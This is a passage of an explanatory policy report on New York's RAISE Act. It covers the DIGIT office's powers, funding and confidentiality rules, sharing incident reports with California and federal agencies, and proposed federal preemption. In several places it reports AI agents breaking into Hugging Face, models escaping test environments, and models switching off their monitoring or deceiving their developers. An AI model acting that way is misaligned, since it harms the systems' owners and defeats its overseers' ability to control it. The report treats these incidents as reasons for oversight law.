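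The June text was closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to companies that had spent heavily on training (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*) and banned them from releasing unsafe models (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). The National Law Review reproduces the June text's longer list of reportable incidents.

| | June 2025 text | Final text |
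|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models | All frontier developers for incident reports; those with more than $500 million in revenue for most other duties |
| Cheaper models | Covered if a developer used a frontier model to train them and spent more than $5 million on computing | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
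| Incidents to report | Actual harm, and events that raised the risk of it, such as stolen weights, failed controls or a model acting on its own | Four narrower events, three of which require harm |
| Releasing an unsafe model | Banned | Allowed, but a large developer must publish how it weighs the risks |
| Registration | None | Required of large developers |
| Regulations | No new office to write them | DIGIT may write them |

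Under the final text, a large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model, and must then do what it has described. Edwards writes that companies now need only provide a warning in their safety plans, but the text doesn't quite require even a warning.

The switch from spending to revenue helps young companies. A well-funded startup could spend several hundred million dollars on training before it earned $500 million in a year. The June text would have imposed every duty in the act on such a company, but the final text imposes only the lighter duties of a smaller developer until its revenue grows.

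The narrower list of incidents and later start date mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The June text would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so New York would probably have had a law in force that required a report of failed controls even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether its experimental models were operating in New York, since the act applies only to models with a connection to the state.

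The RAISE Act as introduced required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState. Earlier drafts also protected employees who told the company or the attorney general about dangers. Attorney General Letitia James's office has since publicized a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous or illegal AI development. The act does not protect those workers, although New York's general whistleblower law may cover some of them.

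In return, the state gained registration, the fee on developers and the power to make rules.

### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the disclosure statement that large developers file with DIGIT to give:

- the developer's name and any other names it does business under;
- the addresses of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
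- its major owners;
- a main contact and two backups for questions from DIGIT or other government bodies.

The rule on owners is much stricter for private companies. They must list everyone who holds at least 5 percent or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only those who own at least 50 percent. Many public companies have no such owner, so a developer that named several investors while it was private might name none after going public.

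Filing the statement is closer to registration than to licensing. DIGIT does not test the company or approve the statement, and section 1428 gives no grounds for rejecting a complete statement or revoking it. A developer with a bad safety record can meet the requirement by filling in the form accurately and paying its share of the state's costs.

DIGIT could use the form to collect more than the items listed above, because it decides on the form and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". For example, it could ask each developer to list the frontier models it uses internally. Developers must renew the statement after any material change, so DIGIT would learn about an important new internal model without waiting for a quarterly summary. A company could object that the section is meant to identify developers and their owners, and that questions about models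 belong in a regulation.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, without their contacts' details, so anyone will be able to check whether a well-known developer is missing. The act does not exempt the statements from public records requests. A journalist could therefore request the ownership information in them, though a general exception, such as the one for trade secrets, might apply.

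### What DIGIT does with reports

DIGIT must review incident reports on much the same terms as Cal OES, but it has more freedom to share what it receives. Unlike Cal OES, it has express permission to pass on internal-use summaries as well as incident reports. It must also consider sending either kind of document to the attorney general where appropriate, though it may decide against doing so. California's law has no such requirement. Before sharing a report, DIGIT may weigh the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas Cal OES must.

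DIGIT also has some bargaining power over the internal-use summaries. If a developer asks to file them less often than quarterly, the office could ask for fuller summaries in return.

From January 1, 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report for the governor, the legislature's leaders and the senior members of two technology committees. It must contain:

- anonymized, combined information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed;
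- anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models;
- any changes to the act that it recommends;
- other developments relevant to the act's purposes.

In New York, one office, DIGIT, will both report on incidents and recommend changes to the law. California divides this work between Cal OES and the Department of Technology. DIGIT can therefore draw on confidential information when it makes recommendations, even if the reasons it publishes have to be vague. The act does not expressly require DIGIT to put its annual report online, but nothing in it prevents that.

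### Confidentiality and a wrong section number

New York's Freedom of Information Law lets the public request state records. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports, including those that DIGIT passes to another government body. It is also meant to exempt the internal-use summaries, but it appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", which covers the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish. The duty to send DIGIT internal-use summaries is in section 1422.

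Someone seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. A court would probably disagree, because another part of the act requires DIGIT to accept the summaries confidentially and limit which staff can see them. The trade secrets exception would also protect parts of many summaries. But a developer's lawyer who notices the error has a reason to keep the first summaries short. The legislature could remove the doubt by changing one number.

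### The power to make rules

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt regulations to implement the act. It also lets the office consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples are providing information about what happened after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

The first example would let DIGIT demand more than a few sentences about an incident, which Cal OES cannot do. DIGIT could require a second report, perhaps 30 days later, that explained the cause, described what the developer had changed and included the relevant logs. If a large developer then sent nothing, the attorney general could argue that it had failed to transmit a document the act required, a violation that carries the act's larger fines.

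The section says DIGIT "may consider" additional requirements, and a company could argue that this doesn't let the office impose them. That reading would make the sentence nearly pointless, since any office can consider requirements without a law allowing it. The section's title, "Rulemaking authority", also suggests that lawmakers meant DIGIT to act on its conclusions.

The limits of the new requirements are less certain. DIGIT cannot rewrite the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it might create a separate duty to report lesser events, such as a model's escape from a test environment that hurt nobody, and call this additional reporting. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A developer could challenge it by arguing that DIGIT was restoring a broad list of incidents that the legislature had replaced with a narrow one. New York's courts have rejected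 agency rules on similar grounds. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down limits on smoking in public places because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

A rule requiring developers to meet a certain level of safety would be even harder to defend, because the extra requirements described in section 1429 are all about information. DIGIT also cannot change the computing or revenue thresholds, though it can recommend changes in its annual report.

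Neither EconoTimes' report on DIGIT's registration portal nor coverage of Hochul's September announcement about the office mentions a draft regulation. New York agencies must normally allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule. Developers will therefore probably start reporting in January under the statute alone, without an official explanation of terms such as "materially increased catastrophic risk".

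### What DIGIT can punish

The act gives DFS broader power to make rules than to enforce them, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes both powers as broad. DIGIT can impose penalties itself only for a missing or false disclosure statement or an unpaid share of the state's costs.

The attorney general must sue to enforce the act's other requirements. If a large developer conceals an incident, fails to submit an internal-use summary, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks a promise in its framework, DIGIT can only refer the matter to the attorney general. Attorney General James's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will decide how to handle these referrals. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, so a case the unit declines will usually go no further under this law.

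A developer that pays DIGIT's fine of $1,000 a day instead of registering risks much larger penalties as well. The act adds the daily fine to any other penalty, including those the attorney general can seek when a developer fails to file a required document, which seems to include the disclosure statement.

The penalty provision applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, although it does define frontier models and large frontier developers. A court would probably read the phrase as a frontier model that belongs to a large developer, but a company contesting a fine could make DIGIT argue the point first.

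### Demanding documents and stopping a model

DIGIT can ask the contact named in the disclosure statement for the records behind an incident report. The act makes that person responsible for "receiving inquiries" but does not require an answer. It also does not authorize DIGIT to issue a subpoena, question employees, enter a building or test the model.

DFS has much stronger powers over its traditional industries than over AI developers. It can examine a bank's books and revoke an insurer's license. Those powers come from the state's banking and insurance laws and apply to the companies those laws cover. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, and it does not make AI developers DFS licensees or let DFS examine them. An AI company that also held a DFS license to transmit money would answer to DFS for that business, but the license would not clearly let examiners look at how the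 company trained its models.

It is less clear whether DIGIT can use subpoenas. The Financial Services Law, which mainly covers financial products and fraud, gives the superintendent general power to investigate and to subpoena witnesses and documents. DFS could argue that this power applies to any law it administers, and that it cannot hold a fair hearing about a false disclosure statement without evidence. A developer could reply that lawmakers would have included a subpoena power in the RAISE Act if they had wanted DIGIT to have one. The act preserves remedies that exist under other laws, but this helps DFS only if the superintendent's subpoena power already covered such investigations.

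The attorney general's powers are clearer. New York's Executive Law lets her subpoena a business she suspects of repeated fraud or illegality and ask a court to stop the conduct. DIGIT's most reliable way to get a reluctant company's records may therefore be to persuade her office to subpoena them, which it can do only if it suspects a violation.

The RAISE Act does not let DIGIT or the attorney general order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. It forbids large developers to operate in New York without a current disclosure statement, but the only remedies for breaking that rule are financial. A company that has registered and paid can keep running a model even if DIGIT considers it dangerous.

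New York may soon be able to test models even though DIGIT cannot demand access to them. On November 10, Hochul announced a state center that will independently test frontier systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The center could examine models already on sale, but it would need the developer's cooperation or a new law to examine one that a company was using only internally.

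### Hochul's "kill switch"

At a news conference on September 21, 2026, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The term has at least two meanings. One is a technical way for a developer to shut down its own model, which a bill in Congress by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require. The other is a legal power for the government to order a shutdown. Edwards included both in describing the idea.

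DIGIT probably could not introduce either one by regulation, because section 1429 mainly concerns information, while the first is a requirement about how companies build and run their systems and the second is a new enforcement power. DIGIT could perhaps require developers to publish whether they can shut down each model and how long that would take. A developer that promised this ability in its framework would also have to maintain it or face a fine.

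A real kill switch would therefore need new legislation. A bill called the TERMINATOR Act would add to the RAISE Act's safeguards in several significant ways, according to Clark (2026) in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*. In late November, while signing a five-year ban on selling toys that contain AI chatbots, Hochul said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

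Edwards called the September announcement a significant reversal for a governor who had weakened the RAISE Act a year earlier. Circumstances had also changed, since several developers' agents had broken out of test environments that summer and Newsom had already revived the kill switch in California.

### Reactions to the final law

Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York's technology industry, welcomed the agreement on the day Hochul signed the act. Tech:NYC (2025) called largely aligning the act with California's law "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and said it would make expectations clearer for companies that operate in both states. When Hochul proposed DIGIT the next month, Tech:NYC (2026) praised it as a source of clear and consistent rules. A White House official, by contrast, told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

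Gounardes's press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says the act sets a new minimum standard for AI safety and became law despite millions of dollars of lobbying by large technology companies. He and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, stood beside Hochul in September when she announced the next steps.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has complained that under SB 53 the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. The same complaint applies to New York's act, because the final law requires no audits and gives DIGIT no inspection powers.

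The industry group Tech:NYC values the law because it resembles California's, while safety advocates hope DIGIT will use section 1429 to require more of companies. Each follow-up report or additional filing that DIGIT requires would make the two laws less alike. If DIGIT writes few rules, companies will be able to send nearly the same documents to both states, and New York will get little information that California does not.

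## How New York is staffing and funding its office

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, nine months after she signed the RAISE Act and just over three months before it takes effect.

Marc Gilman is the office's deputy director for the RAISE Act. He is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and an adjunct professor at Fordham Law School, according to Spangler. That background suits much of the job, since someone who has run a compliance department knows how a company can satisfy a rule on paper while changing little. It is less useful for judging whether a model that disabled its monitoring has stopped doing so.

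Gilman had earlier preparations to build on. After signing the act, Hochul brought together DFS, the state's information technology office and its emergency agency to prepare for it, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). DFS employees with knowledge of technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were to join "in the coming weeks and months". WRFA does not name a director or say how many people DIGIT will hire or how many will be technical specialists.

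Gilman's title is also a hint that DIGIT will have other work under Hochul's broader plan for it, so some later hires may spend little time on frontier models.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 52 days before the deadline. A spokesperson declined to specify what the state would do to companies that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Registration should not strain a small staff, because only a few companies are large enough to have to register. The harder work starts on January 1, because incident reports can arrive at any time from then on. The first internal-use summaries will probably follow by the end of March.

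New York's fiscal year starts on April 1, so the 2026-27 budget covers only the law's first three months. Press coverage of the September and November announcements gives no budget for DIGIT, whereas California has published the positions and funding for Cal OES's work on SB 53. Hochul must propose the next budget by February 1, 2027, and it will be the first to cover a full year of DIGIT's work under the act.

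### What developers will pay

Large frontier developers will pay for the office. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, DFS charges them "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs such as a share of the department's overhead. The act sets no amount or due date, and it does not specify what the shares are proportional to, so DFS could divide the cost equally, or by revenue, number of models or amount of business in New York.

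The choice could matter a great deal to individual companies. Suppose DIGIT costs $5 million a year, the low end of California officials' estimate for the Frontier Model Division and its board, and eight large developers share the cost. The revenues below are invented.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Payment if shares are equal | Payment if shares follow revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three technology conglomerates | $300 billion | $625,000 | $1.5 million |
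| Each of three large AI companies | $30 billion | $625,000 | $150,000 |
| Each of two smaller AI companies | $5 billion | $625,000 | $25,000 |

A conglomerate could object to the revenue method because most of its income might come from advertising or online shopping. Smaller companies could also reasonably object to equal shares, since they would pay as much as a conglomerate. All of these amounts would be small relative to the companies' revenue. Under equal shares, even a developer with only $500 million in revenue would pay about an eighth of one percent of it.

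Large developers will also pay for DIGIT to handle incident reports from smaller frontier developers and members of the public, who pay nothing toward that cost.

The act forbids a large developer from operating in New York without "paying the required share", but a developer cannot pay until DFS sends a bill. DFS could copy the method it uses for virtual currency companies. It bills them every quarter based on an estimated budget, then corrects the total once it knows the year's actual cost.

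DFS also had to pay for Gilman's salary and the portal before it could charge any AI developer. DFS gets most of its money from charges on banks and insurers, so those industries may have covered some of DIGIT's start-up costs. DFS might later try to recover the money from AI developers, who could reply that the act makes them pay only for costs incurred after it took effect.

The penalty for not paying an assessment is also unclear. DIGIT may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean a fine on top of the debt, in which case a company that ignored a $625,000 bill would owe $1.25 million. It could also mean only that DIGIT may collect the original $625,000. A company would then lose little by paying late, because the act's $1,000 daily fine applies to missing or false disclosure statements, not late payments.

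### The risk of depending on a few companies

Funding DIGIT with developer fees instead of general tax revenue means the office does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money when the state runs short. If incidents become more common and DIGIT needs more staff, the companies that build the models pay for the additional staff.

DIGIT still needs the legislature's approval to spend the fee revenue. New York's constitution requires an appropriation before an agency can spend state money, including money it has collected from industry. Lawmakers could therefore keep DIGIT small even if developers were willing to pay for a larger office.

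With so few companies paying, losing one or two would also noticeably raise the share for the rest. If two of the eight companies in the example merged with others or fell below the revenue threshold, an equal share would rise from $625,000 to about $833,000. A company is unlikely to leave New York to avoid a fee of this size, since it would have to stop offering its models there.

A dispute over the formula is a more serious danger. If the three conglomerates refused to pay while they challenged it in court, DIGIT would lose 37.5 percent of its income under equal shares and 90 percent under the revenue method. The state would have to lend the office money or delay hiring. A successful challenge to the whole act would end the fee. Spangler reported that President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to bring such challenges.

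Companies that pay for a regulator may also expect some influence over it. A developer covering 30 percent of DIGIT's budget would have good reason to question each new staff position. But DFS sets the charge and the developer cannot switch to a cheaper regulator, so paying gives it less leverage than a customer would have. Funding the office from general tax revenue would avoid this problem by spreading the cost over millions of people, but it would leave the office more exposed to cuts in a bad budget year.

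### What happened when DFS took on virtual currency

DFS has built a program for an unfamiliar technology before. In June 2015, it began requiring most companies that handled virtual currency for New Yorkers to obtain a license, known as the BitLicense. Approvals came slowly. The payments company Circle received the first license in September 2015, a subsidiary of Ripple the second in June 2016, and the exchange Coinbase the third in January 2017. Kraken, another exchange, left the state instead of applying. In 2020, DFS added a conditional license that let newcomers start by working with an approved company.

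Funding took even longer. DFS charged $5,000 for a virtual currency license application. It could bill banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, but it could not bill virtual currency license holders until the legislature authorized it in April 2022. DFS adopted the billing rule a year later. Its virtual currency team eventually grew to around 60 people.

The Coinbase case shows what the program could do and how long it took. By late 2021, the company had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about possibly suspicious transactions. DFS examiners had already found weaknesses in its compliance system, and the department later installed an independent monitor. In January 2023, six years after licensing the company, DFS made it pay a $50 million penalty and commit another $50 million to improving compliance.

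The department is still adding requirements. In November 2026 it told virtual currency companies to update their advertising policies by May 10, 2027, with attention to verifiable claims, clear disclosures and paid promoters (*New York sets May deadline for crypto firms to update advertising policies* (2026)).

DIGIT starts with the authority to charge the companies it oversees, which the virtual currency program lacked for seven years. But delays at DIGIT would affect companies differently. Virtual currency companies already serving New Yorkers could continue while DFS considered their applications, if they had applied on time. Companies new to the state generally had to wait for approval, so they had reason to complain about a backlog. AI developers do not need DIGIT's approval to release a model. If unread reports piled up there, no company would lose a sale, and the public would have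 no easy way to find out.

### The cybersecurity rule is a closer precedent

In March 2017, DFS brought in a cybersecurity rule that required the companies it licenses to run a security program, report serious incidents within 72 hours and certify their compliance every year. The rule covers New York-chartered banks, licensed branches of foreign banks, insurers, brokers and BitLicense holders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

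Here too, the department took time to build up. It created a separate cybersecurity division in 2019 and brought its first enforcement case under the rule in July 2020, more than three years after the rule took effect.

DFS's use of incident reports is encouraging for DIGIT. From January 2020 through May 2021, companies reported 74 ransomware attacks to the department, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Staff noticed that attackers kept using the same few methods to get in, including phishing emails and exploiting outdated software. In June 2021, DFS published advice on blocking those methods. It tightened the rule in November 2023 and began requiring companies to report any ransom payment within 24 hours.

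DIGIT could work in much the same way, by looking for patterns in what developers report, publishing advice and then using its rulemaking power to ask for more information. DFS's existing staff know how to run a confidential reporting system, follow up on late filings and question companies about stolen passwords or model weights.

DFS has also started to deal with frontier AI, but as a security threat to the companies it regulates. On May 21, 2026, it sent the financial industry two letters about models that can speed up the discovery and use of software flaws (Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to expect questions about the letters in examinations, because DFS often follows guidance with targeted enforcement. It added that suppliers may take on obligations through their contracts with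 regulated companies, so a developer that sells a model to a bank may already have to meet some DFS security requirements. Examiners would not learn from the letters how to test a model inside the company that built it.

### Where frontier AI is different

DFS needed many cases to produce its ransomware advice. It supervises around 3,000 companies, and 74 attacks were enough to show what the attackers had in common. DIGIT will oversee a handful of large developers and may receive only a few incident reports a year, because the law defines incidents narrowly. Its staff will have to understand each incident on its own, which takes more technical knowledge than counting how often the same weakness appears.

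Cybersecurity examiners also have established practices to check against. They can check whether a bank requires a second form of identification at login, and most specialists agree that it should. DIGIT has no comparable checklist for determining whether a developer has stopped a model from deceiving its monitors. The RAISE Act makes developers describe their own methods, so DIGIT would often be comparing a company's conduct with its own promises.

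Hiring will probably also be harder for DIGIT than hiring cybersecurity specialists is for DFS, because many people with experience of frontier models work for the companies DIGIT oversees. DFS can recruit cybersecurity specialists from banks, consulting firms and other agencies, since nearly every large organization employs some. New York may have to compete with other states for the remaining AI candidates. In a national survey of state technology officials, 75 percent of respondents said they lacked enough staff to oversee their own governments' use of AI, StateScoop reported.

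The law firm Alston & Bird writes that DFS now has direct regulatory authority over large AI developers outside finance. This authority covers registration and reporting, but the RAISE Act does not let DIGIT examine an AI company as DFS examined Coinbase. The department's tough reputation rests partly on such examinations.

### The attorney general's unit

DIGIT's main partner will be the ASSET Unit, which Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit. James's office was still hiring for it at the time, according to EconoTimes, so DIGIT and the ASSET Unit may both still be recruiting when the law takes effect.

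The unit has many duties besides enforcing the RAISE Act. StateScoop lists privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety among the unit's subjects. The unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. Many of those cases will have an identifiable victim, so a RAISE Act case, which might concern a paragraph missing from a confidential summary, could easily get lower priority.

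Still, the unit should make DIGIT's referrals more useful, because some of the people who receive them will have technical knowledge. James's office also has the whistleblower portal it publicized in September, which may bring in information that a developer left out of its reports. The act does not require the attorney general to tell DIGIT what employees have disclosed, so the two offices will need their own arrangement for sharing it.

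### Scientists at Binghamton and elsewhere

New York's universities may supply some of the technical expertise that DIGIT lacks. On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). She said "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." More than 80 scientists are to take part while staying at their home institutions. They will test the safety and security of advanced models and develop ways to measure both, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

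The center has far more money than DIGIT would have in the example above. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and SUNY initially invested $25 million in research. The state is adding operating and capital support, and the scientists can use Empire AI, a $500 million computing program for researchers.

In January, SUNY described the planned center as an academic hub for technical research. By November, the plan had expanded to include helping DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, Chip Dispatch reported. The center will do this at the state's request. The RAISE Act does not mention the center or give it any powers, and DIGIT does not have to follow its advice.

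Reviewing frameworks is a sensible place for scientists to start because the documents are public, apart from any redactions. A group that studies how models behave could tell DIGIT when a proposed test would miss the danger it is meant to detect, or when one developer's safeguards are much weaker than another's.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries would be harder to share. The act lets DIGIT send them to "other governmental entities", which probably includes a state university such as Binghamton. But the center's interim directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, work at private institutions, and many of its scientists may too. DIGIT could perhaps hire a few of them as consultants and authorize them to see particular reports. It would first have to check whether they advise, or receive research money from, the developers whose reports they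 would read.

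## Sharing reports with other states and the federal government

Cal OES and DIGIT will often receive reports about the same event. From January, a developer whose model runs in both states must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours and to Cal OES within 15 days. Illinois, whose governor signed a similar law in July 2026, will require reports too. No federal law requires AI developers to report such incidents, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act both include provisions in case one is passed.

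### When a federal report can replace a state one

Cal OES and DIGIT may each adopt a regulation that accepts a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting rules. The two states set almost identical conditions. The federal reporting standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document does not have to require that the state receive any reports.

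The state office decides whether a federal rule qualifies. A developer that wants to use an approved rule notifies the office, and is treated as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it follows the federal one. Breaking the federal rule would also violate state law. If the rule later became too weak to meet the conditions, the office would have to withdraw its approval.

Because guidance documents can qualify, a state could make a voluntary federal standard binding on the companies that choose it. For example, if the Department of Commerce published nonbinding advice on reporting AI incidents and Cal OES approved it, a developer that opted in and then ignored the advice would be breaking California law.

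The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer using a federal rule to send each incident report to DIGIT and federal authorities at the same time. The California text published by CounselStack has no such requirement. If Cal OES approved a federal rule and every developer chose it, the agency might stop receiving incident reports from developers and would then have little to put in its annual report. It would still receive the internal-use summaries, which a different section of SB 53 requires.

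Neither office appears to have approved a federal rule, and there are few to approve. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The law firm adds that these clauses could help the states in court. Judges sometimes find that a federal law overrides a state law even though Congress did not say so, usually because the two conflict. Accepting compliance with federal rules reduces that conflict. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly overrode the state laws.

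### Passing reports to other governments

DIGIT's greater freedom to share reports extends to recipients outside New York.

| | Cal OES | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| May it send incident reports to the federal government? | Yes | Yes |
| May it send them to the other state's office? | Unclear | Yes |
| May it send internal-use summaries to either? | No express permission | Yes |
| Does the law protect a report after it leaves the state? | No express protection | Only from requests under New York's own records law |

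California's list of recipients includes "appropriate state agencies", which in a California statute normally means California agencies. Someone could argue that the phrase also covers New York's DIGIT, but a cautious official at Cal OES might want clearer permission. New York's law refers to "other governmental entities" without limiting them to New York, and suggests that DIGIT consider how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues and whether agencies need to coordinate.

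DIGIT can therefore send California everything that developers file in New York, while Cal OES may not be able to do the same for New York. For incident reports, this difference mostly affects timing. A report forwarded by DIGIT could reach Cal OES up to 12 days before California's deadline. The difference matters more for internal-use summaries, because a developer may give the two offices summaries on different schedules or with different details, and only DIGIT clearly has permission to share its copy for comparison.

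Neither law requires an office to share anything with another state or the federal government, even in an emergency. Neither names a federal recipient, but the most likely one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for a center to share intelligence about AI threats to critical infrastructure, linking CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mintz's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026). That center would be a natural place to send a report of a cyberattack by a model, but less so for a report that a model had deceived its developer.

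Sharing a report also weakens its protection from public records requests. New York cannot exempt a document from California's records law or the federal Freedom of Information Act. California exempts incident reports "submitted to" Cal OES under SB 53, but that exemption might not cover a report that DIGIT forwarded. The general exceptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would cover some of what a developer writes, but might not cover a plain account of a model switching off its monitoring.

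A written confidentiality agreement could solve part of this problem. California's records law lets an agency share an exempt document with another government body without losing the exemption if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act restricts how a recipient uses a report, so a federal agency could use one to start investigating the company.

### Narayan's proposal for a national channel

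In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Narayan (2026) proposes sending New York's reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. He is mainly concerned with models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. He cites the Hugging Face break-in, which happened after OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block high-risk hacking.

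DIGIT is part of DFS, a financial regulator that already exchanges confidential information with its counterparts in other states. New York could therefore share reports through existing channels instead of building a secure system and persuading other states to join it. One such platform is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which state regulators use to license mortgage lenders and money transmitters.

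Narayan argues that New York could do this without a new law. Section 1422 supports his view that DIGIT may send the reports, since a financial regulator in another state is a governmental entity. It does not settle whether a platform built for financial supervision may carry AI reports, or whether they would stay confidential there. If New York used NMLS, for instance, it could not simply rely on the federal law that keeps information shared on that system confidential, because that law protects sharing among officials who oversee mortgages or other financial services. Cal OES, the state office with the most obvious use for DIGIT's reports, is not a financial regulator, so the law might not protect reports shared with it.

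Many of the other recipients would have little use for them. A bank supervisor in a state with no frontier AI law usually has no authority over AI developers and may have no staff who can interpret a risk assessment. The supervisor could alert the governor or warn local banks about a model that was good at breaking into their systems, but a short warning from DIGIT would be more useful for that than a developer's full summary.

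Sharing reports more widely also makes a leak more likely. DIGIT must limit who sees the internal-use summaries, which would be harder if dozens of agencies had them. Developers would probably write less in their summaries if they expected officials in 50 states to read them. An agreement between the few states with frontier AI laws would avoid most of these difficulties, although California might first have to clarify what Cal OES can send.

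### The federal litigation task force

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, launched the task force on January 9, 2026.

The executive order cannot cancel a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must agree to block the law. Commerce was due to publish its evaluation of state AI laws by March 11. The order singled out only one state law, a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

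In April, the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law. This was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes.

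That argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate discrimination. The government would have to argue something else, such as that the laws burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak. No federal lawsuit against either law is publicly known.

### Bills that would override the state laws

Congress has more power than the task force to end the state offices' role. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would have reported accidents to CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI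 regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called overriding state laws a "non-starter".

On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than the states do. It includes any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the break-in, which neither state's law did.

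Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of statute the clause targets, so the word "new" apparently does not exempt existing laws.

Under the federal bill, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. Cal OES and DIGIT would have no such right. California moved the reports from its attorney general to Cal OES in 2025, and the bill would in effect move them back. DIGIT would probably also lose its power to demand more information about an incident. Laws that apply to businesses generally would remain in force, so the bill should still allow suits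 like the one California filed against OpenAI under its older laws.

Congress could spare companies from filing the same report several times without overriding state law. The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. That matches New York's deadline and is much shorter than California's usual one, and the bill covers more kinds of incident. Cal OES and DIGIT could probably accept the federal requirement under their equivalence clauses. An override would also bar states from requiring more than the federal government does.

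A House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would also require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress required reporting without overriding state law, the equivalence clauses would apply in practice for the first time.

#### After the November elections

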